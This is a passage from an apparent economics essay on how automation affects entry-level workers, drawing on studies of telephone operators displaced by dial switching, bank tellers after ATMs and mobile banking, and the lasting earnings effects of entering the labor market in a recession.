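Because the census did not ask about pay until 1940, Feigenbaum and Gross scored each occupation by the median earnings of the women in it that year. The average score of working women aged 16 to 25 fell by about 1 percent after a switch. It fell by 1.9 percent for those aged 16 to 20, and the change for those aged 21 to 25 was too small to distinguish from zero. These scores can capture a move from the switchboard to a lunch counter, but not a pay cut within the same occupation.

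### Tracing operators through family trees

Feigenbaum and Gross found it harder to follow the operators themselves, because researchers usually match people between censuses by name, and most women changed their surnames when they married.

The study linked operators' census records using FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. A grandchild who knows an operator's maiden and married names may have attached census entries under both names to the same page. About 35 percent of the 1920 operators had a page on the site, and about half of those pages had a link to the next census. This produced a sample of 16,253 operators followed from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940.

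Women with descendants interested in genealogy are not a random sample, so Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women the method tends to miss. They also checked that operators in cities that switched were no more or less likely to be found. They then matched operators with working women from the same neighborhood of about 1,000 people who were of similar age and had the same race, family origins, marital status and parental status. They matched about three-quarters of the operators, with nearly five neighbors each on average. Comparing each operator with her neighbors removes the effects of anything that affected the whole city in those ten years, such as a factory closing.

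The equation for an outcome ten years later is

$$Y_{i,t+10} = \beta_1(\text{operator}_i \times \text{switched}_c) + \beta_2\,\text{operator}_i + \delta_{ct} + \phi X_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\beta_2$ measures how operators differed from their neighbors in cities that did not switch, and $\beta_1$ measures how much larger or smaller that difference was in cities that did. For example, in cities that did not switch, operators over 25 were 39.5 percentage points more likely than their neighbors to be working as telephone company operators ten years later. In cities that switched, the gap was 13.9 points smaller.

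### The operators ten years later

Across all ages, a switch to automatic dialing made an operator about 8 percentage points less likely to be in the same job ten years later, closing about a third of the gap between operators and their neighbors. The effects differed by how old the operators were when the census first recorded them in the job.

| Outcome ten years later | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 | Ages 26 and over |
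|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company operator | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Other job in the telephone industry | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| In any job | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paid occupation than before, if working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |
| Average pay of occupation, if working | −5.9% | −6.4% | −4.0% |

*Effect of a switch on operators relative to their neighbors, in percentage points except in the last row.*

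Older operators were the most likely to stop working altogether. Among those over 25, the share with a job fell by about 7 percentage points, roughly half as much as the share still working as operators. For younger women, the estimated fall in employment is smaller and less certain, and it is not statistically significant in the strictest comparison, which compares each operator only with her matched neighbors. Operators in cities that switched were also somewhat more likely to move away, especially those over 20.

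Very few of the operators who lost their jobs found another in the same industry, unlike the German factory workers whose employers moved them to better jobs at the same plant. AT&T's new jobs were for technicians who maintained the switching equipment, and the company filled them mostly with men, so most of the displaced women had to leave the firm to find work.

The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed displaced operators in two cities for a report published in 1933. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's summary, 18 of the 78 women were working for the telephone company again a year after the switch, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had jobs in other industries, including ten in shops, eight in clerical work and seven at the private switchboards of other businesses. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work were unemployed first and then earned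 less than before. The sample is too small to generalize from, but it covers the months just after the switch, which the ten-yearly census misses.

Neither source shows how many operators the companies dismissed. Operators quit so often that a company with two years' notice could have let most of the posts empty through resignations, or filled them with temporary staff. A woman whom the census recorded as an operator in 1920 and a restaurant worker in 1930 may have lost her job the night her exchange was automated, or she may have quit in 1922 and later had no switchboard to return to.

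The youngest operators were incumbents too. Women who were operators at 16 to 20 and still had a job ten years later were in occupations that paid about 6 percent less than the ones they would have had if their city had kept its switchboards. That estimate does not change in the strictest comparison, while the estimate for those over 25 shrinks to between 2 and 3 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Feigenbaum and Gross stress that older operators, who had invested most in the job, suffered most. That is true of employment, but occupational pay fell at least as much for the young.

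This evidence is limited in two ways. The estimate covers only the women in this youngest group who were working at the end of the ten years, about 35 percent of operators and neighbors together. The rest had mostly married. Also, the 6 percent loss reduced an advantage that the youngest operators would otherwise have had. In cities that did not switch, they ended up in occupations that paid about 11 percent more than their neighbors' occupations. A switch removed more than half of that lead, but on average their occupations still paid no less than those of women who had never worked a switchboard.

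### How certain is it that newcomers escaped?

The claim that newcomers adapted depends heavily on the finding that their employment did not change, but that estimate has a wide margin of error compared with the effect being studied. If every would-be operator had gone without work, the share of young women with jobs would have fallen by 0.66 points. The estimate of +0.03 is only 1.6 standard errors from that figure, and ruling a value out usually takes roughly two. The data therefore make the worst case unlikely but don't exclude it, and they can't exclude a smaller loss, such as a third of would-be operators finding no work.

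The table of occupations makes it more plausible that most of them found work. If they had stopped working instead, the share of working women in secretarial and restaurant jobs would have risen only slightly, by the proportional amounts given above. The actual gains are several times larger, and the restaurant gain is four times its standard error.

The effect on wages is even less certain. The 1940 census recorded earnings in 1939, so Feigenbaum and Gross compared women in the 72 cities that switched between 1938 and 1940. They also compared young women with older women and with men in the same places. They found no systematic fall in pay, but they can't rule out changes of 10 percent in either direction. A 10 percent loss would be larger than the one they found for incumbents.

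They also did not follow any would-be operators. The newcomers' results are averages over every working young woman in a city, at least 98 percent of whom would not have been operators in any case. A rough calculation shows how much an average can hide. Suppose that nobody but the would-be operators changed occupation. For ages 16 to 20, the average logarithm of occupational pay fell by 0.019, and 1.88 percent of working women were no longer operators, so the change for each of them is

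$$\frac{-0.019}{0.0188} \approx -1.0,$$

which means that they went into occupations that paid more than 60 percent less. That is steep even for a move to restaurant work, so either the estimate is too high or other young women moved down as well. But even at the favorable end of the margin of error, the loss is about a third. The same arithmetic for incumbents aged 16 to 20, spreading their loss over those whom the switch pushed out of the occupation, gives about 40 percent. Per lost job, teenage newcomers may have taken as large a cut in occupational pay as teenage incumbents did.

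Newcomers may have recovered sooner. At ages 21 to 25, women in cities that had switched had almost the same average score as women elsewhere, and many of those in the switched cities had been teenagers when the switchboard closed or soon after. If a bad first job had held them back for long, some gap should be visible. But the margin of error for this age group is wide enough to allow a large loss or a large gain for each would-be operator, so recovery is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Economists have better evidence on lasting damage from bad starts for people who graduate into recessions, because they can follow those people individually.

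### Why other employers took on young women

Employment could have held up for several reasons other than new demand, and Feigenbaum and Gross tried to rule them out one at a time. If newcomers had simply accepted lower pay, wages should have fallen in the occupations they entered, but they did not, within the wide margins above. If newcomers had pushed other women out, young white women should have made up a growing share of secretaries and waitresses. Their share didn't change, so other groups' employment in those occupations must have grown in proportion.

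There is little evidence that the dial itself created work by making telephones cheaper or giving businesses more calls to handle. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they switched, citing the cost of the equipment, and the researchers estimate that dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The switch also produced no extra jobs for young women elsewhere in the telephone industry or at private switchboards. The numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not change when a city switched, which suggests that job growth from electrification and motor vehicles, which were spreading in the same decades, did not coincide with the switch.

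The remaining explanation, which Feigenbaum and Gross favor, is a form of reinstatement. Once the telephone company stopped hiring, employers who had struggled to compete with it for young women could hire them, and created new work for them. The article's example is a doctor who hires a stenographer to take patient notes. Stenography and note-taking already existed, but their use in a doctor's office was new, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period.

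The best evidence for this account is that most of the increase in secretarial jobs after a switch came in local industries that had not employed any secretaries or typists by 1900. There was no significant increase in industries that already employed them. In a 2022 version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross also reported that newspaper job advertisements for the growing occupations increased after a switch. Advertisements are useful because they show employers' demand for workers, whereas a census counts only the people hired.

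One weakness of the argument is that few industries in a small town in 1900 would have had a typist, so the "new" industries probably include a great deal of ordinary office growth. Another is that the pattern does not hold for waitresses, who account for most of the gain. Drugstores were opening lunch counters, which would be a new use of an old job, but the census categories may be too broad to show it. The researchers can't tell whether demand for restaurant workers grew, wages fell by an amount too small to detect, or both.

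The growth of clerical work is also much of the reason young women found other jobs. About 20 percent of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50 percent did by 1950. The comparison between cities removes this national trend, so the trend can't by itself explain why secretarial work grew more where switchboards had closed. But it created jobs these women could take, and typing jobs didn't decline until decades later.

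### Where young women did lose work

Newcomers did not adapt so well in cities where the first years of the Great Depression were most severe. Employment of young women fell there after the telephone company automated, and it fell more where the local slump was worse. It also fell in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing. Factories there mostly employed men, so there were fewer offices and shops to hire the young women whom the telephone company no longer needed.

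Both exceptions fit the argument about new uses. An employer with too few customers has little reason to invent work for newly available workers, and a steel town has less secretarial work to expand. The exceptions also mean that the reassuring national average combines places where newcomers lost jobs with places where they didn't, so it is a poor guide to the prospects of someone who left school in a factory town in 1932, just after the exchange had switched.

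### Does age decide who loses?

Feigenbaum and Gross place the groups on a continuum, from workers with years in the occupation, who have the most skill to lose, to people still at school, who can choose another path. They cite a 2021 study of industrial robots by the economist Anders Humlum, who found that the effects on people's welfare were concentrated among older displaced workers.

Other evidence suggests that losses don't simply rise with age. In a footnote to the 2022 version of their paper, Feigenbaum and Gross wrote that studies of declining occupations, including the Swedish one by Edin and colleagues, broadly find larger losses for younger or less skilled workers. The fall in the youngest operators' occupational pay is consistent with this. Holding the job when it disappears seems to matter apart from age, perhaps because a newcomer can start in an occupation that is hiring, while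 an incumbent has already spent two or three years learning one that isn't.

Advance notice may also have helped newcomers. Feigenbaum and Gross note that companies planned each switch at least two years ahead, which was long enough for a fourteen-year-old to take a typing course. In 2021 they wrote that automation was "probably not" moving faster than that, and in the published article they still expect most automation to unfold over longer periods. They accept that robots, software and AI could affect a much larger share of jobs than the dial did. The dial replaced one task in one industry, and typists, secretaries and waitresses carried on working as before. If a technology had replaced both operators and typists within the same few years, newcomers would have lost the better-paid of their two main alternatives.

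## The view that demand decides: bank tellers

Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they switched to dial, so prices gave customers no reason to buy more service. When automation does lower prices, the extra demand may lead employers to keep hiring. The usual example is the bank teller, an entry-level job that in the United States requires a high school diploma and about a month of training. Banks installed hundreds of thousands of automated teller machines (ATMs), yet there were still more than half a million tellers in 2010.

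The example now appears in arguments about AI. In *Vanguard Chief Economist*, Vanguard's chief economist, Schickling (2026), describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". In *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) disputes the usual lesson and quotes Vice President J. D. Vance telling an interviewer that the country has "more bank tellers today than we did when the ATM was created".

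### Fewer tellers in more branches

The economist James Bessen made the example famous. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), he explains that ATMs took over withdrawals and deposits, which were among a teller's most common tasks, so each branch needed fewer tellers and cost less to run. Banks competing for customers then opened more branches, each of which needed some tellers. Because these tellers handled less cash, they could spend more time on what banks called "relationship banking", which meant selling financial products and getting to know customers, particularly small businesses.

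Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in the average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Multiplying the two changes gives the change in the number of tellers:

$$\frac{13}{20}\times 1.43 = 0.65\times 1.43 = 0.93.$$

By this arithmetic, urban branches employed about 7 percent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, because new branches made up for most but not all of the lost jobs. Banks would have needed 54 percent more branches than in 1988 to keep the number of tellers level.

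The true loss may have been larger, because banks would have opened some of those branches anyway. Autor (2015) notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that deregulation, which let banks open branches more freely, also encouraged this growth. Suppose a group of cities began with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers, and each branch would have kept its 20 tellers without cash machines. The machines' effect then depends on how many of the 43 new branches they caused.

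| New branches that cash machines caused | Tellers without the machines | Tellers with the machines | Effect of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 1,859 | −7% |
| Half | 2,430 | 1,859 | −23% |
| None | 2,860 | 1,859 | −35% |

Bessen's figures can't show which row is closest to the truth. To find out, economists would need to compare cities where banks installed cash machines at different times, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for dial telephones.

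Cloth is a better example of automation creating jobs. According to Bessen, power looms removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard during the nineteenth century, and the number of factory weavers still rose. If each yard took a fiftieth of the labor, factories must have been selling more than fifty times as much cloth. Weavers' pay also rose sharply relative to other workers' pay, because the looms still needed people to run them and the skill of running several at once became more valuable. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, gives cashiers as a more recent entry-level example. Barcode scanners cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19 percent, and the number of cashiers has grown since shops widely adopted scanners in the 1980s. This is weaker evidence than the looms, because the growth could have come from Americans shopping more.

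### How many tellers there are

Published counts of American tellers differ by a factor of two. For the years since 2000, the most useful counts come from a survey of employers, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports on the same basis in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* and later editions.

| Source and date | Tellers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, May 2003 | 538,890 | Jobs on employers' payrolls, full-time and part-time |
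| Bureau of Labor Statistics, May 2011 | 544,150 | The same |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, May 2023 | 340,820 | The same |
| Oks, 2010 | 332,000 | Full-time tellers only |
| Oks, 2022 | 164,000 | Full-time tellers only |

The official series was almost flat from 2003 to 2011 and then fell by 37 percent in twelve years. Oks's count fell by 51 percent between 2010 and 2022. Part-time work explains much of the difference in level between the two, but probably not all of it. For it to explain the whole difference, more than half of all tellers would have to work part-time, but *Tellers*, a page of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide, describes most of them as full-time. The same page gives 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, so the steep part of the fall seems to be over for now.

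Bessen wrote in 2016 that teller employment had grown by 2.0 percent a year since 2000, faster than the whole labor force. Bessen calculated that figure from census surveys of households, adding up the hours tellers worked and dividing by 2,080, the hours in a full-time year. At that rate employment would have risen by 17 percent between 2003 and 2011, but the employers' count rose by only 1 percent. It is therefore safer to say that teller employment held steady until about 2010 than that it grew quickly. Tellers became a smaller share of all workers even between 1980 and 2010, when, according to Autor, their number rose from 500,000 to about 550,000.

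Whether Vance's comparison is true depends on the starting count. Oks calls it wrong, writing that there are far fewer tellers now. But *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives just under 300,000 tellers for 1970, a year after the first American cash machine, and there are slightly more than that today. Even if the comparison is literally true, it can mislead because it leaves out the loss of 200,000 jobs since 2011. People were slow to notice that loss. In October 2019, Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* still used tellers as an example of workers who had kept their jobs after automation.

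### Why banks closed branches

Oks accepts Bessen's account up to about 2010 but argues that smartphones then reduced the need for tellers in a way that cash machines had not. Cash machines took over some of the tellers' tasks, but customers still visited branches, so banks still needed people at the counter. Once customers could check a balance or deposit a check by phone, many stopped visiting. Oks reports that Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Cash machines can't easily explain the timing of these closures, since banks had installed most of their machines years earlier.

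Branch numbers began to fall at about the same time as teller numbers. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, count more than 90,000 American branches at the peak around 2010 and roughly 20,000 fewer by 2023. Banks opened more branches than they closed before 2010, but closures have exceeded openings in every year since then, including 2010 itself, and banks closed over 4,000 branches in 2020.

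With these figures, the earlier arithmetic can be repeated for the years of decline.

| Period | Change in tellers per branch | Change in branches | Change in tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004, urban branches | × 0.65 | × 1.43 | × 0.93 |
| 2011–2023, whole country | × 0.81 | × 0.78 | × 0.63 |

Tellers per branch fell by about 1.8 percent a year in the second period, compared with 2.7 percent in the first. The big change was in the number of branches. If banks had kept opening branches as fast as before, teller employment would probably have held steady or risen. This supports Oks, though the calculation is rough. It divides tellers at banks and credit unions by bank branches alone, and some of the missing tellers may now do similar work under another job title.

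Several studies have tested whether mobile phones caused the closures. Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Bank Competition amid Digital Disruption*, used the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for easy browsing, which reached American counties at different times between 2007 and 2018. Because phone companies might have built networks first in places where banks were already changing, the researchers also predicted coverage from the frequency of lightning, which makes a network more expensive to build and maintain but has no obvious direct effect on banking. Going from no coverage to full coverage reduced the number of branches in a county by 1.3 percent, and by more in counties with many young people.

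That is a small part of a national decline of about 22 percent. The 1.3 percent figure is probably too low for phones as a whole, because comparing counties would miss any effect that reached all of them at once, such as a bank's decision to redesign its whole business around an app. Still, other causes could explain much of the decline. Narayanan and colleagues emphasize the profit that banks make from customers who leave money in accounts paying little interest. People who are comfortable with digital banking tend to move their savings to accounts with better rates, so branches that serve them earn less. In the most recent years, banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in the areas with the most rate-sensitive customers and under 2 percent in the areas with the least.

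Whether a bank closes branches also depends on its owner's aims. Alves (2024), in *The impact of information and communication technologies on banks, credit, and savings*, found that private banks cut their branches by an average of 11 percent within five years of 4G reaching a Brazilian town, compared with towns still waiting for the network. Publicly owned banks, which also carry out government policy, kept theirs open even as customers moved their deposits elsewhere. All of this research measures branches, so the effect of phones on teller jobs is an inference, though a small one.

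### What a teller job led to

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, experienced tellers can become head tellers and then perhaps supervisors, or move into sales or lending. Loan officers earned a median of $76,690 in 2025, against $43,030 for tellers. But employers typically want loan officers to have a bachelor's degree, which most tellers don't have.

Few tellers make that move. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, written for the Burning Glass Institute, an American labor-market research group, found that only 4 percent move into better-paid occupations such as loan officer. Kiernan also found that 64 percent of tellers win a promotion within three years, but many of those promotions are only from teller to senior teller. Tellers promoted into a new occupation reach average salaries of about $68,000. However, 83 percent of tellers lack a bachelor's degree, which is usually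 required in most of the eight occupations they most often move to.

Kiernan's smaller dollar figures may draw on career histories that go back some years. The typical promotion raises pay by about $6,750, to $32,500, which is less than the official median for all tellers in May 2023, $37,640. Kiernan also doesn't compare tellers with similar people who started elsewhere, such as in a shop or a call center, so the 4 percent figure can't show whether becoming a teller helped or hurt. Studies that follow tellers over decades, as Edin and colleagues followed Swedish workers, are hard to find.

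If the 4 percent figure is right, the teller job led few people to better-paid work, so the main loss for most would-be tellers would be the job itself, a full-time office job open to people without a degree. How much that matters depends on what they did instead, which nobody seems to have measured.

The work also changed for those who stayed. *What bank tellers can teach us about how automation will impact jobs* (2019), from the regional workforce board KentuckianaWorks, estimated that cash machines could do about 60 percent of a teller's duties. It reported that tellers needed more education than before and more training in sales and customer service. The official entry requirement is still a high school diploma, but banks have also created "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who must know about lending and sell the bank's products. According to Kiernan, these posts paid nearly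 $70,000 when banks introduced them in the early 2010s and now pay about $52,000, even though relationship banking was the human task that was supposed to become more valuable.

Newcomers seem to have borne much of the decline in teller jobs. Kiernan reports that teller job postings fell by almost two-thirds after 2010, while employment, by the measure used there, fell by nearly 30 percent. Postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, and banks may have advertised some of the same work as universal banking, but the gap is what one would expect if banks cut teller jobs mainly by not replacing people who left. The Bureau's projection for the next ten years implies the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 44,700 fewer teller jobs by 2035 but 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. If banks fill every opening, about 31,300 tellers will leave the occupation each year and banks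 will replace six out of seven. The occupation can keep shrinking at that rate without dismissals, at least where the remaining branches are close enough for staff to transfer, and still take in many young people.

### When the cash-machine outcome recurs

How much more people buy when a price falls is the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales for each one percent cut in price. Economists sometimes say that automation raises employment if the elasticity is above one, but that is true only when labor is the whole cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the elasticity and $s$ the share of the cost of each unit that goes on the labor being automated. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, cutting labor per unit by one percent lowers the price by $s$ percent, and sales rise by $s\varepsilon$ percent. For small changes, employment $L$ therefore changes by

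$$\%\Delta L = (s\varepsilon - 1)\times \text{percentage cut in labor per unit},$$

and rises only if $\varepsilon > 1/s$. If tellers' pay were 40 percent of the cost of running a branch, a made-up figure, the elasticity would have to be above 2.5. The condition is stricter still once the cost of the machines is included. For bank branches the relevant customer was partly the bank itself, since a bank opens a branch to win depositors from its rivals, and it can do that even when people are not using more banking services overall.

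*Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026) simulates firms that can hire either people or AI workers, and its results depend heavily on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and about 60 percent of the lost jobs come from reduced hiring and the rest from dismissals. With an elasticity of 2.0, firms expand more and dismissals account for most of the lost jobs. With elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rises by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because growing firms place AI workers in new positions instead of using them to replace people. AI does about a third of the work in every case. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence of how elastic demand is in any real industry, but they suggest that whether job losses fall on newcomers or incumbents can depend on demand for the product as well as on the technology.

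Elastic demand does not protect jobs if customers stop wanting the part of the service that people provide. Bessen separates automation, in which a machine reduces the labor needed for a task, from cases in which a product becomes obsolete or customers start doing the work themselves, as when an airline passenger checks in at a kiosk. The cash machine automated the teller's work, while mobile banking falls mostly into the second group. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because customers no longer needed the service. In 2016 Bessen saw no particular reason to expect major job losses overall from changes in who does the work. That may be right for the economy as a whole, but it was a poor guide to the prospects of a first job at a bank.

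Autor warns against treating the cash machine as a model for automation in general, but Bessen thinks it may be "more a representative example than an exception", based on data on American occupations since 1980. In occupations with average computer use, employment grew by about 1.7 percent a year more than it would have without computers. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers a lot, as when graphic designers with desktop publishing software replaced typesetters. After accounting for this, the net gain is 0.45 percent a year. These are correlations, and growing occupations may simply have bought more computers. The gains were also concentrated in well-paid jobs, while low-paid ones shrank, which is a bad sign for people looking for a first job.

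The remaining work also has to be something employers will give to beginners. Autor's example is a teller who can count money but can't do relationship banking, and so is unlikely to do well in a modern bank. In a few weeks, banks could teach a school-leaver to sell accounts, so newcomers could still get in. But if the remaining task takes years of practice to learn, higher demand will raise the pay of people who already have that practice, and employers may have no reason to hire anyone else.

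## Whether a poor start lowers later earnings and skills

Economists have not tracked the later careers of people who would have become telephone operators or bank tellers, but they have tracked people who finished their education during a recession. These people also found fewer openings than earlier graduates, through no fault of their own. They earned much less at first, and most caught up within ten to fifteen years. Whether young workers shut out of a job by automation would also catch up depends on how closely the loss of one occupation resembles a recession.

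### Telling bad luck from ability

Comparing the pay of people who graduated in good and bad years can mislead. Some students respond to a slump by staying on for another degree, and others move to a region with more jobs. If the most able students stay on, those who graduate in the slump would have earned less anyway. Researchers therefore need a measure of job market conditions that doesn't depend on graduates' choices.

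Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, used dates of birth to solve the problem of students delaying graduation. An American born in 1960 would normally finish college in 1982, so that year's unemployment rate is a matter of luck for that person, whether or not they delayed graduating. Kahn applied the method to white men who graduated between 1979 and 1989.

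Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, had much larger records. They matched about 70 percent of Canada's university students and graduates from 1976 to 1995 with income tax files and employers' payroll data up to 1999, and studied the men. Unemployment rose by different amounts in different provinces, so they could compare men who graduated in the same year into better and worse job markets. For men who graduated in year $c$ and first lived in province $r$, they fitted

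$$\bar{y}_{crt} = \alpha + \beta_e\,UR_{cr0} + \phi_t + \theta_r + \gamma_e + \chi_c + u_{crt},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average logarithm of earnings in calendar year $t$ and $UR_{cr0}$ is the province's youth unemployment rate at graduation. The next four terms remove whatever is common to a calendar year, a province, a year of experience or a graduating class. What remains, $\beta_e$, is the effect of one extra point of unemployment at graduation on earnings $e$ years later.

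They also replaced each man's actual graduation year with the year he was due to finish, based on when he started and how long his program lasted. One extra percentage point of unemployment lowered earnings in the first two years by 1.83 percent using the actual year and 1.82 percent using the due year. If students had timed their graduation to avoid slumps, the two figures should have differed.

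In *Unlucky Cohorts*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2018) covered everyone who entered the American labor market from 1976 to 2015, including high school dropouts and others who never went to college. Their surveys did not record where or when people started work, so they calculated a typical unemployment rate for each state and year of birth. For people born in California in 1980, it combines the rates from the years when that group usually leaves school, both in California and in the states to which Californians usually move. People don't choose where or when they are born, so their reactions to a slump can't affect the measure. It gave much the same results as a simpler method that assumed people had started work in the state where they lived when surveyed.

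### How large the loss is and how long it lasts

Altonji, Kahn and Speer (2014), in *Cashier or Consultant?*, give a fourth estimate, for Americans who graduated from 1974 to 2011. In a large recession, the average graduate earned about 10 percent less in the first year, partly because they found less work and partly because their hourly wages were about 4 percent lower. The New Republic's *What's the Cost of Graduating in 2009?* gives the size of the loss found in Kahn's study, as summarized by Peter Orszag, then the White House budget director.

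| Study | Newcomers | Rise in unemployment | Loss at first | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | White male US graduates, 1979–1989 | 1 point | 6–7% of wages | Still significant after 15 years |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Male Canadian graduates, 1976–1995 | 5 points, among the young | 9% of earnings | Half after 5 years, none by 10 |
| Altonji and colleagues | US graduates, 1974–2011 | 4 points | 10% of earnings | Average of 1.8% a year over 10 years |
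| Schwandt and von Wachter | All US entrants, 1976–2015 | 3 points | 11% of earnings | 2.6% after 10 years, then fading to zero |

Three of the four studies estimate that a recession initially lowers earnings by about a tenth. Kahn finds a much larger and longer-lasting loss for each percentage point of unemployment. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest this may be because the men in Kahn's sample graduated around the severe recession of the early 1980s. *The Impact of Labor Market Entry Conditions on Initial Job Assignment* estimates an even larger loss in Austria, about 6.5 percent of lifetime earnings for each extra percentage point of local unemployment. This is so far above the other results that it is unsafe to apply it elsewhere.

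To see what such a loss amounts to, take the Canadian figures and suppose that the loss shrinks by one percentage point a year, from 9 percent in the first year to nothing in the tenth. As a share of one year's pay, the total is

$$9+8+7+6+5+4+3+2+1+0 = 45 \text{ percent}.$$

If pay stayed level for ten years, this would be a loss of 4.5 percent, close to the 5 percent that Oreopoulos and colleagues calculated from the actual figures. Pay in fact rises quickly in the first ten years, so the later, smaller percentage losses apply to larger sums. The median graduate in their sample lost about 22,000 Canadian dollars over the decade, at 2005 prices, which is nearly 90 percent of the roughly 25,000 earned in the first year. For all American entrants, the loss is about 60 percent of an average year's earnings. Schwandt and von Wachter call this an upper bound because the largest percentage losses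 come when pay is lowest.

Swedish workers already in declining occupations lost 2 to 5 percent of their earnings over 28 years. Graduating in a recession lowers earnings by a similar percentage, but over a much shorter period.

People with less education lose more from a poor start. Among American entrants, college graduates lost about half as much as the average, while high school dropouts and nonwhite workers lost the most. Much of the difference came from time out of work, as dropouts had a substantial loss of employment and college graduates had no significant one. Fernández-Kranz and Rodríguez-Planas (2017), in *The Perfect Storm*, also found larger and longer losses in Spain for people without a degree.

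The earnings loss may also return later in life. Von Wachter (2020) reports in the review *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* that earnings gaps fade after ten to fifteen years but reopen in middle age, when health also worsens. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020) found in *Socio-Economic Decline and Death* that Americans who came of age in the early-1980s recession died at higher rates from their late thirties. Most studies stop too early to detect effects this late.

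### How graduates catch up

Most of the Canadians who graduated in a slump found work. Their unemployment rose only briefly, so missing years of experience explain little of their earnings loss. High-paying firms cut hiring more than low-paying ones in a slump, and graduates took jobs at smaller firms that paid everyone less. Oreopoulos and colleagues attribute 40 to 50 percent of the lasting loss to this difference between employers.

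The unlucky graduates recovered in two stages. For the first four or five years, they changed jobs more often than luckier graduates and tended to move to better-paying firms. After that they moved less often, and the remaining pay gap closed mostly through raises from their existing employers. Topel and Ward found similar job-changing in ordinary young men's careers, but the unlucky graduates also had a pay gap to close.

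Not everyone could catch up in this way. Oreopoulos and colleagues ranked graduates by the pay typical for their university and subject. After a five-point rise in unemployment, the top fifth earned about 7.5 percent less in their first year and had nearly closed the gap after four years. The bottom fifth earned about 15 percent less at first and still about 7.5 percent less after ten years. This group changed employers little more than usual and stayed at lower-paying firms.

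The researchers explain this with a model in which moving becomes harder with age, as people marry and buy homes. Strong candidates get enough offers to reach a good firm before that happens. Weaker candidates get fewer, and some settle before they have caught up. In simulations, larger initial shocks and wider pay differences between firms each leave more people stuck. In the model, everyone would eventually recover if moving did not get harder. Other explanations also fit the data, such as employers learning only gradually how good a worker is, and the researchers did not test them against each other.

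When unemployment rose two or three years after graduation, the loss was much smaller than when it rose at graduation, and Oreopoulos and colleagues could no longer detect this smaller loss after five to seven years. Recessions therefore hurt newcomers more than people who started work slightly earlier. By contrast, teenagers who already worked as telephone operators when the job was automated seem to have fared no better than those who came too late to get it, though the margins of error are wide.

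### Skills as well as pay

Lower pay doesn't necessarily mean lower skill, since the same person may earn less at a worse firm. In *The Effect of Labor Market Conditions at Entry on Workers' Long-Term Skills*, Arellano-Bover (2022) measured skill directly, using cognitive tests of adults in nineteen countries. People who had faced higher unemployment between the ages of 18 and 25 scored lower at 36 to 59. Unemployment between 26 and 35 had no such effect, which suggests that what people gain in their early twenties is hard to replace later. Most of the loss was among people whose parents had little education.

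The kind of firm young workers join may partly explain why a poor start lowers their skills. Arellano-Bover used repeated tests of the same people in Germany and found that young workers' skills grew faster at large firms than at small ones. Young workers disproportionately end up at small firms in a recession, which could reduce their learning even if they have jobs.

If so, the first employer should matter even when there is no recession. Arellano-Bover (2024) tested this in *Career Consequences of Firm Heterogeneity for Young Workers*, using Spanish social security records. Because large firms may choose better applicants, the study relied on changes in which kinds of employer were hiring while the overall economy stayed the same. Young people who started at a larger firm because of such changes had substantially higher lifetime incomes. Arellano-Bover and a colleague also found that the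 value of work experience depends on the firm where a worker gained it. This held even for workers who had lost their jobs and started again elsewhere, so they seem to have taken the skills with them.

The test scores measure general abilities, so they can't show whether a lawyer who reviewed fewer contracts at 25 is a worse lawyer at 45. But they give some reason to doubt that an entry-level job is interchangeable with any other job at the same wage.

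### When a trainee's occupation declines

An automated occupation usually doesn't recover the way an economy does after a recession. The nearest evidence on that kind of loss comes from West Germany, where most young people in the early 1980s trained for one of about 300 recognized occupations, usually in a three-year apprenticeship. Social security records track 852,872 people who finished this training between 1981 and 1983, daily for 25 years. They spent an average of 439 days unemployed, though almost 30 percent were never unemployed.

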